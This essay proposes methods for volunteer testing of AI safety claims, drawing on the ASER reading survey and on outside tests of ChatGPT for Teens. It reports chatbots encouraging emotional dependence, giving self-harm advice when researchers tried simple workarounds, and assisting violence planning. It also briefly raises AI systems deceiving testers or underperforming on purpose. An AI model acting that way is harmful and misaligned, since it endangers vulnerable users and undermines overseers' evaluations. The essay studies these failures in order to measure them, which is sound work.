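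The launch also did little to change ChatGPT's manner. The testers used a 13-year-old's account and a 17-year-old's to send 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and similar subjects, and most replies were practically the same in both rounds. When asked its favourite colour, ChatGPT said it was probably deep blue. When a tester said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." The second reply is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's written statement that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Whether naming a favourite colour conflicts with that statement is more debatable, and without a measure of agreement between scorers, it is hard to tell how many of the failures were similarly debatable.

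### The parental alerts

The most serious dispute concerns the alerts to parents. Common Sense Media created more than a dozen new accounts for fictional teenagers, each facing a crisis that involved suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, and linked each one to a parent's account. All the conversations, which lasted from under five minutes to an hour, included explicit disclosures, but no parent received an alert.

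Alerts did arrive on two accounts that testers had been using for weeks. On the first, before the launch, they sent 990 prompts, 541 of which the psychiatrists had classed as serious. The parent got two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious message. On the second, after the launch, they sent 450 prompts, including 251 serious ones, and the parent again got two alerts, both within an hour of the testing on those topics. Common Sense infers that alerts depend on an account's accumulated history rather than on how alarming a particular message is. If so, a teenager who had used ChatGPT for homework for months and then mentioned suicide for the first time might not trigger an alert.

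While reviewing a draft of the assessment, OpenAI told Common Sense that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. In a statement to the Associated Press, reported in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company argued that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active, which would make the findings inaccurate.

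Both explanations fit most of the evidence. The accounts that produced alerts had weeks of sensitive conversations behind them, as Common Sense stresses, but they had also been linked to a parent for weeks. A new account linked more than three hours before the conversation could show which explanation is right. Common Sense checked its records and found that some of the accounts met this condition and others did not, and it stands by its interpretation. Fowler (2026), writing on behalf of Common Sense in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, adds that the testers saw failures well beyond the three-hour window.

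Neither account of the test gives the number of such failures, which largely determines how much they prove. If OpenAI's system catches half of all conversations like these, it would still miss four out of four about once in 16 attempts, so four misses on properly linked accounts would prove little. It would miss ten out of ten only about once in a thousand attempts, so ten misses would be much stronger evidence that it catches fewer than half. Publishing the age of each link next to the result would have done much to settle the argument.

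Even if OpenAI is right about the cause, the test revealed a delay that parents needed to know about. A parent who links the accounts because they are worried about their child may get no warning that night. According to Common Sense, OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help pages only after seeing the draft. The eating-disorder alerts announced in August did not go live until 10 September. FOSI's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls*, a separate outside test with a simulated teenager, also found that some of the controls worked, but it lists delayed enforcement among its concerns.

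### What exactly OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's other replies mostly concern the purpose of the safeguards. Common Sense found that a teenager could easily leave Study Mode during the hours a parent had set. OpenAI confirmed that this was intentional, and that it had chosen a flexible design over a lock after consulting education experts and teenagers (Fried, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*). The announcement had said that Study Mode would be "on by default", and it was. Many parents would probably have expected more, but the promise was at worst misleading.

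OpenAI also says that it estimates users' ages and moves those it thinks are under 18 to the teen version. To check this, testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, with frequent references to middle school and puberty. Some told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies reflected the stated age, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version. Fried reports that OpenAI said the system deliberately relies on several signals, can take up to two weeks to classify a user, and applies some weaker protections in the meantime.

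By that account, the testers stopped halfway, and nobody can tell from their results what would have happened in the second week. They did establish that a child can spend a week in the adult version. According to the announcement, teen mode applies if the system estimates that a user is under 18 "or they state their age is between 13 and 17". OpenAI evidently means an age given at registration, but a parent could easily think this includes an age the child tells the chatbot.

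OpenAI says its own larger-scale data show an increase in crisis hotline resources displayed to users under 18 over the same period. This doesn't contradict Common Sense's result. A fixed set of prompts measures how the system's responses to the same messages change between two dates. The number of hotlines displayed also depends on how many teenagers use ChatGPT and what they talk about, so it could rise even if the response to any given message got worse. OpenAI's data would be the better guide to what teenagers experience if outsiders could examine them.

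ABC News notes that Common Sense receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies whose services it evaluates. OpenAI's funding makes it awkward for the company to dismiss the group's criticism. Common Sense shows the companies its findings before publication and considers factual corrections, but it doesn't let them approve or edit the results.

### *Safety Not Found*

In November 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group formerly called the Center for Countering Digital Hate, published a second, harsher test of ChatGPT, *Safety Not Found*. Its researchers posed as children to check OpenAI's claims about parental alerts, self-harm and emotional dependence. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), the group judged 41% of the replies harmful, rising to 82% when the researchers tried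 simple ways around the safeguards. The parental alerts failed in almost all cases.

The result on alerts agrees with Common Sense's. It would be strong confirmation if the group had linked its accounts well ahead of time, but Newsroom America doesn't report when the group linked them.

The two tests' findings on harmful advice are hard to reconcile. Common Sense found that ChatGPT generally did not supply methods of self-harm. The Center says that ChatGPT recommended ways to self-harm and drugs to induce vomiting, and wrote a goodbye letter for a simulated 13-year-old. Both groups tested much the same promises and published their results only weeks apart. The Center's researchers may have pushed harder, counted some replies as harmful that Common Sense's clinicians would have accepted, or used accounts with different settings. Newsroom America's report doesn't include the number of prompts,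 a definition of a harmful reply or a response from OpenAI, so readers can't use it to tell which explanation is right.

The 41% is a share of the replies to prompts that campaigners wrote, so it doesn't measure how often real children get harmful answers. In an August 2025 test, which CommBox's *Fake friend* summarises, the group judged 638 of 1,200 replies harmful, or 53%. The fall to 41% is weak evidence that ChatGPT has become safer, because the earlier test used the interface for software developers instead of the app, and the two figures therefore describe different systems. To measure a trend, the group would have had to repeat the same prompts on the same kind of account, as Common Sense did.

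These tests can have consequences before anyone resolves such differences. Oregon sued OpenAI in November for allegedly misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety, and the Center says its earlier research is helping the state's case.

### Dangerous abilities, with and without safeguards

Schools and developers with a product to sell gain from high scores, but on tests of dangerous abilities, developers gain from low ones. If a model does poorly on a test of chemical-weapons knowledge, for example, its developer can release it without expensive protections. On these tests, the error to look for is therefore a score that is too low.

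A developer can arrive at such a score honestly. Its testers may count the model's refusals as wrong answers, give it too few attempts, or leave out tools that a determined user would have. In principle, outsiders can show that the developer's figure was too low by getting a much higher score from the same model, because a model can't demonstrate an ability it lacks (lucky guesses and leaked questions aside). A lower score shows very little, since the outsiders may have tried less hard.

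In practice, outside testers can seldom use this advantage, because they get the model only with its safeguards on. Testing a model without safeguards measures what it could do if its protections failed or somebody stole it, while testing it with safeguards measures what people can get out of the product as it stands. Neither result can replace the other. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argued that developers should publish both, and found that most published only one. Of the models they looked at, only OpenAI's o1 had full results of both kinds. Anthropic had reported on versions of Claude that seldom refused requests, and Google only on Gemini with its safeguards in place.

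To show why both are needed, the researchers tested four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with chemistry questions that relate to dangerous work but are mild enough not to set off the filters. They then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
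|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

On the knowledge test alone, o1 and GPT-4o would have looked alike, although GPT-4o answered half of the dangerous requests and o1 answered very few. If only refusals had been tested, o1 would have looked much like Gemini, but o1 scored much higher on the knowledge test and would be more worrying if its safeguards failed. Bowen and colleagues present this as a demonstration, not a formal evaluation. Their cut-offs for high risk were arbitrary, and all four models are now long out of date.

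Selected outsiders have gained better access since then, including some of OpenAI's assessors for GPT-5 and the organisations that Anthropic allows to use Mythos instead of the more restricted Fable. Volunteers who open an ordinary account will get Fable. If it refuses a dangerous question, they still won't know whether the model is able to answer it. Volunteers therefore mostly cannot check a developer's claim that its model lacks some dangerous ability, but they can check a claim that its product refuses certain requests, at least in areas where the questions themselves are safe to ask.

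### Which products get tested

On this evidence, benchmark scores that anyone can rerun deserve a fair amount of trust, but promises about a product's features need checking one at a time. There is too little public evidence to tell how often developers' claims about dangerous abilities are wrong. All of these judgements rest on a small and far from random set of tests.

Testers mostly look where they expect to find problems. Common Sense had rated ChatGPT a high risk in October 2025, and an unacceptable one for mental-health support a month later. It also published its doubts about the teen version in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. The Center for Countering Digital Harm campaigns against technology companies. Neither group was likely to run thousands of prompts on a feature it thought worked, and a test that found nothing wrong would have made less news. Their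 results can show that particular promises failed, but the promises they chose to test probably failed more often than developers' promises do overall. Epoch's comparison may understate the failure rate, since it covers one famous public test on which a false score would have been easy to expose.

Giving many products the same prompts reveals the safer ones as well as the failures. For a report published in March 2026, the Center tested how ten chatbots responded to users who seemed to be planning violence. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that eight of them assisted in more than half of their replies. Perplexity assisted every time, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. In Canada, the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) ran the same series of attacks on several systems, in English and French. The share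 of harmful replies ranged from under 2% on the most resistant system to about two-thirds on the most permissive. Results vary so widely that a bad result for one company's chatbot is poor evidence about another's.

Even these comparisons use topics on which the testers expected trouble. ASER could describe rural India because its volunteers went to a sample of villages rather than the ones with the worst schools. To learn how reliable a developer's safety claims are in general, a network would similarly have to list the testable claims and check a random sample of them.

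## Choosing a claim and writing a test for it

Before a network samples developers' claims at random, it must remove the ones that no outsider could check. A claim is checkable if an ordinary customer can observe the behaviour it describes and its wording is specific enough that a test could show it to be false.

### What an ordinary account shows

| Type of claim | What a tester with an ordinary account can see | What needs private access |
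|---|---|---|
| Product promises | Whether the feature works on the tester's own accounts | Why it failed |
| Refusal and error rates | The rate on the tester's own prompts | The rate across all users |
| Equal behaviour across languages | Differences between replies to the same script | How the company trained and tested its safeguards in each language |
| Dangerous capabilities | Whether the product refuses | What the model can do without safeguards |
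| Security | Login protection and other visible features | How well the company guards its models and data |
| Internal procedures | What the company has published | Whether staff follow it |

Product promises are the easiest to check because everything happens on devices the testers can hold, including the parent's and the teenager's phones. A claim that a product refuses certain requests is nearly as easy to check.

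Volunteers may be better placed than specialists to compare how a model behaves in different languages. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) lists a narrow focus on English among the common criticisms of AI benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that researchers use to compare models. A network with members in a dozen countries already includes speakers of several languages, whom a laboratory would need to hire.

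Testing for dangerous capabilities requires private access, which developers give to only a few outsiders. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, reports that OpenAI gave some outside evaluators of GPT-5 a "helpful-only" version, with no filters and no training to refuse harmful requests. xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai reported giving similar access, and Google switched off the filters on Gemini 2.5 Pro for its evaluators. The institute found no mention of outside safety testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

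Volunteers should not test weapons-related claims. If the safeguards hold, the tester learns little about the model. If they fail, the tester may get dangerous instructions and will need an expert to judge whether they would work. Publishing the prompts could help someone else get the same instructions, but keeping them secret would stop readers from checking the result. Covert testing in this area suits official bodies such as the US Government Accountability Office, which did some in 2026.

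Claims about internal procedures are often too vague for anyone to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding for a young industry. The more basic problem is that most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, and a company that has promised only to consider a pause can hardly break that promise. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation.

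### What auditors with private access can do

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far readers can rely on an audit. At each higher level, the auditors take less of the company's information on trust. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
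| 2, moderate | Months | Deeper access to key systems, records of decisions and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal communications | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus inspections of hardware and buildings at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

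The paper recommends Level 1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes Levels 3 and 4 as out of reach for now. A typical Level 1 conclusion would be that the auditors spent three weeks testing a system and found no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Volunteers with ordinary accounts would not reach even Level 1.

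The paper argues that tests of public products can't replace this access. A company may use its most dangerous systems only internally, or give selected customers versions with fewer safeguards. As systems become more complex, their replies will reveal less about how they work. A capable system might also deceive its testers or do badly on a test on purpose.

The paper also warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws a conclusion that is true of one part of a company but not of the whole. An auditor may approve the flagship product and miss a riskier one, or approve a product whose filters change the following week. Parts that are each safe may be unsafe in combination. A company may also protect its public service well while leaving its models easy to steal.

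These arguments are strong against using volunteers to judge whether a company is safe, but much weaker against using them to check a promise about a product. A parent doesn't need the company's organisation chart to find out whether an alert will arrive. An auditor who spent three weeks sending prompts through the programming interface could miss a broken alert, because the alerts exist only in the app. Volunteers also test the version customers are using that day, whereas auditors don't confirm that they have the same system as the public until Level 2.

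Volunteers could be most useful in testing for harms that arise from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence and encouragement of self-harm. The paper finds that California's and New York's laws on advanced AI don't cover these harms, and that companies' own safety policies cover them only partly.

### How ASER kept its test simple

ASER's volunteers get two or three days' training, according to the RISE Programme, a research programme on school systems. This is enough because ASER is a "floor" test, which checks only for basic skills, and every child from 5 to 16 takes the same one.

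ASER Centre's *ASER 2024 assessment tasks* sets out the four tasks in the reading test and the instructions to volunteers. The easiest task is a set of common letters, followed by a list of short, familiar words. The third is a Grade 1 paragraph of four sentences, each with at most six words. The hardest is a Grade 2 story of seven to ten sentences.

The volunteer starts with the paragraph, which is near the middle of the range. A child who reads it fluently with no more than three mistakes goes on to the story. Otherwise, the child moves down to the words, picks any five and must read four correctly. A child who passes tries the paragraph again, and one who fails moves down to the letters, where the pass mark is also four out of five. The volunteer records the highest level the child reaches. Most children do only two or three of the tasks, and reading and arithmetic together take about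 seven or eight minutes.

The volunteer tests each child alone and aloud, because a written test would be useless for a child who can't read the instructions. Most of the pass rules involve only counting, but volunteers have to judge whether a child reads "like she is reading sentences, rather than a string of words".

A test of an AI product could copy ASER's short tasks and exact pass marks, but not the way its volunteers move between easier and harder tasks. ASER can skip tasks because reading skills build on one another, so a child who can read a story can almost certainly read the words in it. An AI system's failures have no such order, so testers have to run every script. ChatGPT for Teens, for example, gave a crisis hotline far more often for substance use than for depression. Testers who skipped depression because the system had done well on substance use would have missed the worse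 result.

ASER is also designed to record the best a child can do. Volunteers put the child at ease, let the child choose the paragraph and offer another chance after a careless slip in arithmetic. This makes sense for measuring a skill, but the same approach would make an AI product look better than it is. A teenager in trouble gets whatever reply comes first, so testers should record that reply and never retry for a better one.

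### How well ASER's test works

ASER Centre cites three studies of whether its test is reliable (gives consistent results) and valid (measures what it is supposed to measure). Agreement was "substantial" when the same examiner tested a child twice, and "satisfactory" between different examiners. In 2010, the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab, a research centre that runs experiments on poverty, used ASER's tasks alongside other tests to evaluate one of Pratham's reading programmes. ASER Centre says the comparison gave compelling evidence that its test was valid.

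Results for Development's *Bringing Learning to Light* (2015), an outside evaluation of citizen-led assessments in India, Mali, Senegal and East Africa, reached a similar conclusion: "What they measure, they measure well." As part of that work, ACER's *Report on the concurrent validity and inter-rater reliability studies of Uwezo* (2015) compared Kenyan volunteers' scores with an expert's scores for the same answers. Results for Development reports high agreement in studies of both Uwezo and ASER. The evaluation was not completely independent, because the Hewlett Foundation supported it and had supported citizen-led assessments.

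Several of these studies used the Early Grade Reading Assessment (EGRA), an international oral test, or measures adapted from it, as their standard of comparison. *Pitfalls of Measuring Comprehension with EGRA* (2025) reports that the test's one-minute limit ties comprehension scores to reading speed, because slow readers don't get far enough to answer every question. EGRA is still a reasonable check on whether ASER identifies fluent readers, but less convincing evidence about how well they understand what they read.

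A test can give consistent results for each child and still be poor at measuring progress. Johnson and Parrado found that temporary effects explained only 5% to 9% of the variation in ASER scores between states, but a third to a half of the variation in how much those scores changed from one survey to the next. For changes in district scores, the figure was over 75%. Someone using ASER to identify the quarter of states with the biggest reading gains would get about a third of them wrong. Sampling error explains little of this, and Johnson and Parrado suspect that local partners run the survey in slightly different ways. An AI testing network could have the same problem when it compares two versions of a product, even if its scorers agree on every reply.

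A test this basic also leaves a lot out. ASER doesn't directly test whether children understand what they read, although Johnson and Parrado note that reaching its top level is strongly associated with understanding a Grade 2 text. The test also can't identify which older children read well for their grade. A policy brief from the Association for the Development of Education in Africa (ADEA) cites a survey in which 71% of Level 6 pupils could read a Level 2 story. We can't tell from that figure how many of them could cope with a Level 6 book.

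A failure on a floor test is therefore stronger evidence than a pass. A 12-year-old who can't read a simple story has a serious problem, but one who can may still be far behind. Similarly, a chatbot that ignores a plain statement of danger has failed, but one that responds properly may still miss subtler signs. A ten-minute script also can't show how months of daily use affect a teenager. Schwartz and colleagues make a similar criticism of benchmarks, saying that most use a single question and reply and so miss how people come to use and rely on a product.

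### Turning a promise into a test

Suppose a developer promises that "parents are notified when a teenager appears to be in crisis". This wording is broader than OpenAI's, and testers would have to define nearly every word of the promise before testing it.

The network first has to decide which accounts the promise covers. It could choose accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17 in one country, each linked to a parent's account with notifications turned on. Given the dispute over OpenAI's three-hour delay, testers should link the accounts at least a day ahead and record the time. Half the accounts could have two weeks of past homework questions and the other half none, to help determine whether alerts depend on an account's history.

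The network must also define what counts as appearing to be in crisis. It should begin with clear cases. Child psychiatrists could draft messages in which a fictional teenager says plainly that they are in danger now, and keep only those that every psychiatrist, judging independently, thinks a parent should know about. Hints and dark jokes matter too, but a developer could fairly dispute whether any single one signals a crisis.

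An adult tester would begin with ordinary schoolwork, mention having had a bad week and then send the disclosure. If the chatbot asked a question, the tester would choose the closest of a few prepared answers. The tester would end the conversation after a fixed number of messages and never ask about methods of self-harm. The network would also need a comparison script that should not trigger an alert, perhaps about a teenager upset over a poor mark. Otherwise, a system that alerted parents to every sad message would pass.

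The promise has no time limit, so the network has to choose one. An hour seems reasonable for an emergency, but the network should disclose that this is its own standard. Testers should keep checking the parent's phone for three days, the longest delay Common Sense Media recorded, so that they can tell late alerts from missing ones.

A run passes if an alert about the teenager's safety reaches the parent within an hour of the disclosure, through any channel the developer advertises.

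The network's last decision is what result would contradict the promise. One missed alert would contradict a literal reading, but few parents expect a perfect system. The network might decide that "parents are notified" implies at least nine alerts in ten, and call the promise false only if the rate is clearly lower over enough runs to rule out bad luck. If the result is neither a clear pass nor a clear failure, the network should report it as inconclusive.

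The network should send these definitions to the developer before testing begins. If the developer replies that the promise covers less, volunteers can test the narrower promise and publish the reply, which may be as informative to parents as the test.

### Writing a scoring guide

A scoring guide should break a debatable question into smaller ones that scorers can answer from the text. To judge whether a reply encourages emotional dependence, for example, scorers could check whether the chatbot claims to have feelings, asks the user to stay or discourages them from seeing friends. The guide should also include real borderline replies, each with the correct score and a reason. ChatGPT's remark about its favourite colour would be a good example.

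The guide also needs a rule for conversations that break off. *Pitfalls of Measuring Comprehension with EGRA* shows that counting only the questions a child attempted makes comprehension look too high, while counting the unattempted ones as wrong makes it look too low. Suppose volunteers run 20 scripts, five end in an error message and 12 of the other 15 pass. The pass rate is 80% if the network counts only completed runs and 60% if it counts all of them. Choosing between these figures after seeing the results would let the network make the product look better or worse, so it should choose in advance and publish both.

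### Measuring agreement between scorers

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of replies to which two scorers give the same score. This can be misleading, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they score at random. Cohen's kappa allows for this. It takes the agreement above what chance would produce and divides it by the most there could have been:

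kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two volunteers each score the same 100 replies. Both pass 72, both fail 12, and each fails eight that the other passes, so they agree on 84%. Each passes 80% of the replies, so by chance they would both pass 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both fail 4% (0.2 × 0.2), agreeing on 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. The table compares this with a case in which failures are rarer.

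| | Failures fairly common | Failures rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both scorers pass | 72 | 82 |
| Both scorers fail | 12 | 2 |
| Scorers disagree | 16 | 16 |
| Observed agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 68% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.11 |

The scorers agree on 84% of replies in both cases, but when failures are rare, kappa is close to zero. Of the 18 replies that at least one scorer failed, both failed only two. A report that gave only the 84% would hide how rarely the scorers agreed on which replies failed. Since failures are rare in most products worth testing, the network should publish kappa together with the counts behind it.

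Any pass mark for kappa is a convention. A common scale, from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch, labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". USAID includes this scale in a guide to reading tests in Zambia. If kappa is low, the network should find the replies that caused the disagreement, rewrite the scoring guide and have new scorers try it on fresh replies.

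### Translating the test

ASER tests reading in 19 languages. For its 2022 survey, ASER Centre had state teams write stories and paragraphs using words from local textbooks. Reviewers chose four stories and eight paragraphs, and the teams adapted them to each language, replacing anything that would make no sense there. The teams then translated the adapted texts back into Hindi and English for the central team to check.

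ASER Centre still doesn't use the test to compare reading between languages, because some languages have scripts and grammar that are harder to learn. It measures children only against the curriculum for their own language. A network testing AI products has to compare languages if a developer claims that its product is equally safe in Hindi and English. A gap between the two might come from the product, or from a translation that made the teenager sound less desperate.

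Translating back into English would catch errors of meaning but could easily miss a change of tone, so clinicians who speak the language should judge each translated disclosure without seeing the original. The scoring guide also needs adapting. A reply in Kiswahili that gives an American crisis number is no help to a teenager in Kenya and should not pass.

### Using AI models as scorers

A few hundred volunteers could produce more replies than people can read carefully. Schwartz and colleagues note that researchers often have AI models score the answers on large benchmarks, and volunteers will be tempted to do the same. An AI scorer is cheap and doesn't tire or get upset by distressing material.

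AI scorers also make mistakes. Researchers have found that these scorers tend to give higher scores to long answers and to text written by the same model. When comparing two answers, they may pick whichever comes first. A scorer may also give credit for a hotline number even when the rest of the reply talks the teenager out of calling it. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a network would have to check that on the replies it collects.

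Even an accurate scorer can give a misleading total when failures are rare. If 20 of 1,000 replies are bad, and an AI scorer catches all of them but also wrongly fails 5% of the good ones, it will flag 69 replies, of which 49 are fine. The reported failure rate will be more than three times the real one. People should therefore read every reply the scorer fails and a random sample of those it passes, since it may also miss bad ones. The network should use a scorer from a different developer than the product's and keep the same version throughout a round, because an update to the scorer could look like a change in the product.

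### Keeping the questions secret and replacing them

ASER's volunteers carry four versions of the test because they test children at home, where a brother or sister may be listening. ASER Centre also writes new versions so that the questions don't become too familiar. The 2022 survey needed 76 stories and 152 paragraphs across its 19 languages.

New questions can spoil comparisons with earlier years if they are harder. To check for this, ASER Centre gave 72 children in each language all four new versions and one from 2018, with a lunch break so they didn't get too tired. In over 90% of cases, a child reached the same level on the different versions.

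AI testers have more reason to worry about familiar questions, because these can leak into training data, as Schwartz and colleagues warn. Some invited evaluators are protected against this. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's outside evaluators use settings under which the company doesn't store their questions, OpenAI offers something similar on request, and Google neither logs nor keeps evaluators' questions. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI promise not to store or analyse evaluators' test material without permission. Volunteers using ordinary accounts have no such arrangement and should assume that the developer can read a question as soon as they send it.

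With volunteers, the test therefore stays secret only until the first day of testing. That prevents a developer from preparing for that round, but the next round needs new wording. Permanent secrecy would also be a mistake because outsiders could not tell exactly what the test measured, as happened with India's National Achievement Survey. A network could publish its scoring guide and some sample scripts at the start, then release the full set after the round.

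A testing network could also borrow ASER Centre's check by running the old and new scripts on the same version of a product in the same week. If the two sets don't produce similar pass rates before the old scripts are published, the new set is probably harder or easier. If the rates match then but the product later does much better on the published set, the developer has probably fixed the product's replies to those scripts without fixing the wider problem.

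## Drawing the sample and reading the numbers

ASER's volunteers visit only 600 households in each rural district, but because of how ASER Centre picks the households, the results are accurate for the whole district to within about eight percentage points. A network testing AI products also needs a sample, but there is no census of the situations in which people use a chatbot, and it is easy to overestimate how much a large number of replies can prove.

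### How ASER picks its households

ASER Centre uses the census directory of villages as its sampling frame, the list from which it draws the sample. In each district it picks 30 villages at random, with each village's chance of selection proportional to its number of households. Volunteers then survey 20 households in each of these villages.

The two steps balance each other, so every household in the district has the same overall chance of a visit. A village of 400 households is four times as likely to be picked as a village of 100. If both villages are picked, a household in the larger one has a 1 in 20 chance of a visit, compared with 1 in 5 in the smaller one.

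Volunteers walk through the village and stop at every fifth household, so they don't have to list them all. Johnson and Parrado consider this less accurate than a full list, though much cheaper. As families got smaller, 20 households included fewer children, so since 2022 the volunteers have surveyed only households with a child aged 3 to 16. They still record every household they visit, including those that refuse, and ASER Centre uses these records to weight the results.

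Volunteers don't choose which villages they visit. If a flood or an insurgency prevents a visit, ASER Centre picks the replacement, so a team can't swap a remote village for a convenient one. ASER Centre also keeps the list of villages confidential to protect the families.

Some villages stay in the sample for more than one survey. The 2024 sample in each district had 10 villages from 2018, 10 from 2022 and 10 new ones. This "rotating panel" makes estimates of change more precise because some villages are compared with themselves. Adding new villages keeps the survey from always relying on the same few places.

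### Why 600 children count as 136

Suppose half the children in a district can read a simple paragraph, and a survey tests 600 children picked one at a time from the whole district. For a yes-or-no result, the variance is p × (1 − p), where p is the share who can read, or 0.25 here. The variance of the survey's average is 0.25 ÷ 600, and the square root of that, the standard error, is about two percentage points. About 95% of such surveys would give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, so the margin of error is about ±4 points.

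However, ASER samples groups of children from the same village. These children often share a school and have parents with similar education, so testing a second child in a village adds less information than testing a child in another village. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike results within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different groups) to 1 (identical).

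To find the variance of a village's average, add up the variances of its m children and the covariances between every pair of them, then divide by m². Each covariance equals the ICC times the variance of a single result, so the sum comes to:

variance of a village average = (variance of one result ÷ m) × (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

The last part, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, is the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance. Johnson and Parrado put m at 20 and estimate an ICC of 0.18 from the India Human Development Survey. The design effect is then 1 + 19 × 0.18, or 4.42. Dividing 600 by 4.42 gives an effective sample of 136, so ASER's 600 grouped children provide about as much information as 136 picked separately. The margin is about ±8 points, twice that of the simple random sample. A technical paper from ASER Centre reports a district variance of around 0.0016, which also gives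 a margin of about ±8 points.

This calculation simplifies by counting one child per household. Many households have several children, but a result for a single grade uses only a few children from each village. For example, three Grade 3 pupils per village would give a sample of 90 and a margin of about ±12 points, even with a design effect of only 1.36.

Surveyors can also use the formula to improve a survey's design. Testing 200 children instead of 20 in each of the 30 villages would narrow the margin only from ±8.4 to ±7.7 points. Keeping the total at 600 children but testing 10 in each of 60 villages would narrow it to ±6.5. More villages would mean more travel and training, though, so ASER's plan is a compromise.

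### Sampling situations instead of people

Children are separate individuals, but one model serves all of a product's users. If 600 volunteers ask a chatbot the same question, they have tested one system on one question 600 times. A network therefore needs to sample situations, which differ in topic, wording, language, type of account and day. Replies also vary from one run to the next, because a model usually picks its words partly by chance.

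The network can test some conditions in full. If a promise covers three languages and two types of account, testers can cover all six combinations and report each one, much as ASER surveys nearly every rural district. There are too many possible conversations to test, so the network has to sample them. Scripts correspond to the villages ASER samples, and repeated runs of one script correspond to the children within a village.

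Testers need to report results for each language separately because an average can hide poor performance in one. In February 2026, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* put 150 new questions a day to six chatbots for 14 days, with 25 written from each of six regional BBC news services. The best chatbot answered 95.6% correctly, but every chatbot did worst in Hindi. Accuracy across all six was 79% in Hindi, compared with 89% to 91% in the other regions. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, also report large gaps between products, and between English and Spanish, in 151,872 answers about American elections.

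The wording of a test also affects its results. *Measured or Real?* (2026) describes a test of 15 models on 2,365 school science questions, each asked in 32 versions that differed in wording, the order of the answer options and the number of worked examples. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of a single version in identifying which questions were hard for a model was at most 0.65 for any model. Averaging all 32 versions raised it to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than guessing. Some of the models were very small, so current products may be less sensitive to such changes. Even so, a network that writes only one version of each disclosure will partly be measuring the effect of its own wording, so it would do better to write several.

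### Right one day, wrong the next

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has been asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. The charity's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is asked in different ways. Full Fact reports the first results, from ten weeks of testing, in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Staff scored the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

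The chatbots were reliable on many of the questions. Full Fact found clearly inconsistent answers in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Because there were only 22 questions, the results are better evidence that answers can change than of how often they do.

Occasional failures are a good reason to spread testing over time. Suppose a product fails on one day in ten, at random. Testing on one day would miss the problem nine times in ten, and testing on seven days would miss it almost half the time. Ten weeks of daily tests would miss it less than once in a thousand.

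But asking once a day can't establish why an answer changed. The developer may have updated the product, the model may give the wrong answer one time in five on any day, or outside events may have affected the answer. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims before and after publishing its articles on them. After publication, Gemini 3.1 Pro still said that a video of a September 2025 march showed one from May 2026. Grok made a new mistake, saying that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. A correct answer after publication could have come from the new article, an update or luck.

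A network can distinguish random variation from a real change by running each script several times a day over several days. Fifteen runs, for example, could be split into three a day for five days. If the replies vary as much within a day as between days, chance is probably enough to explain the differences. If the three replies from each day agree with one another but differ from those on other days, something has probably changed.

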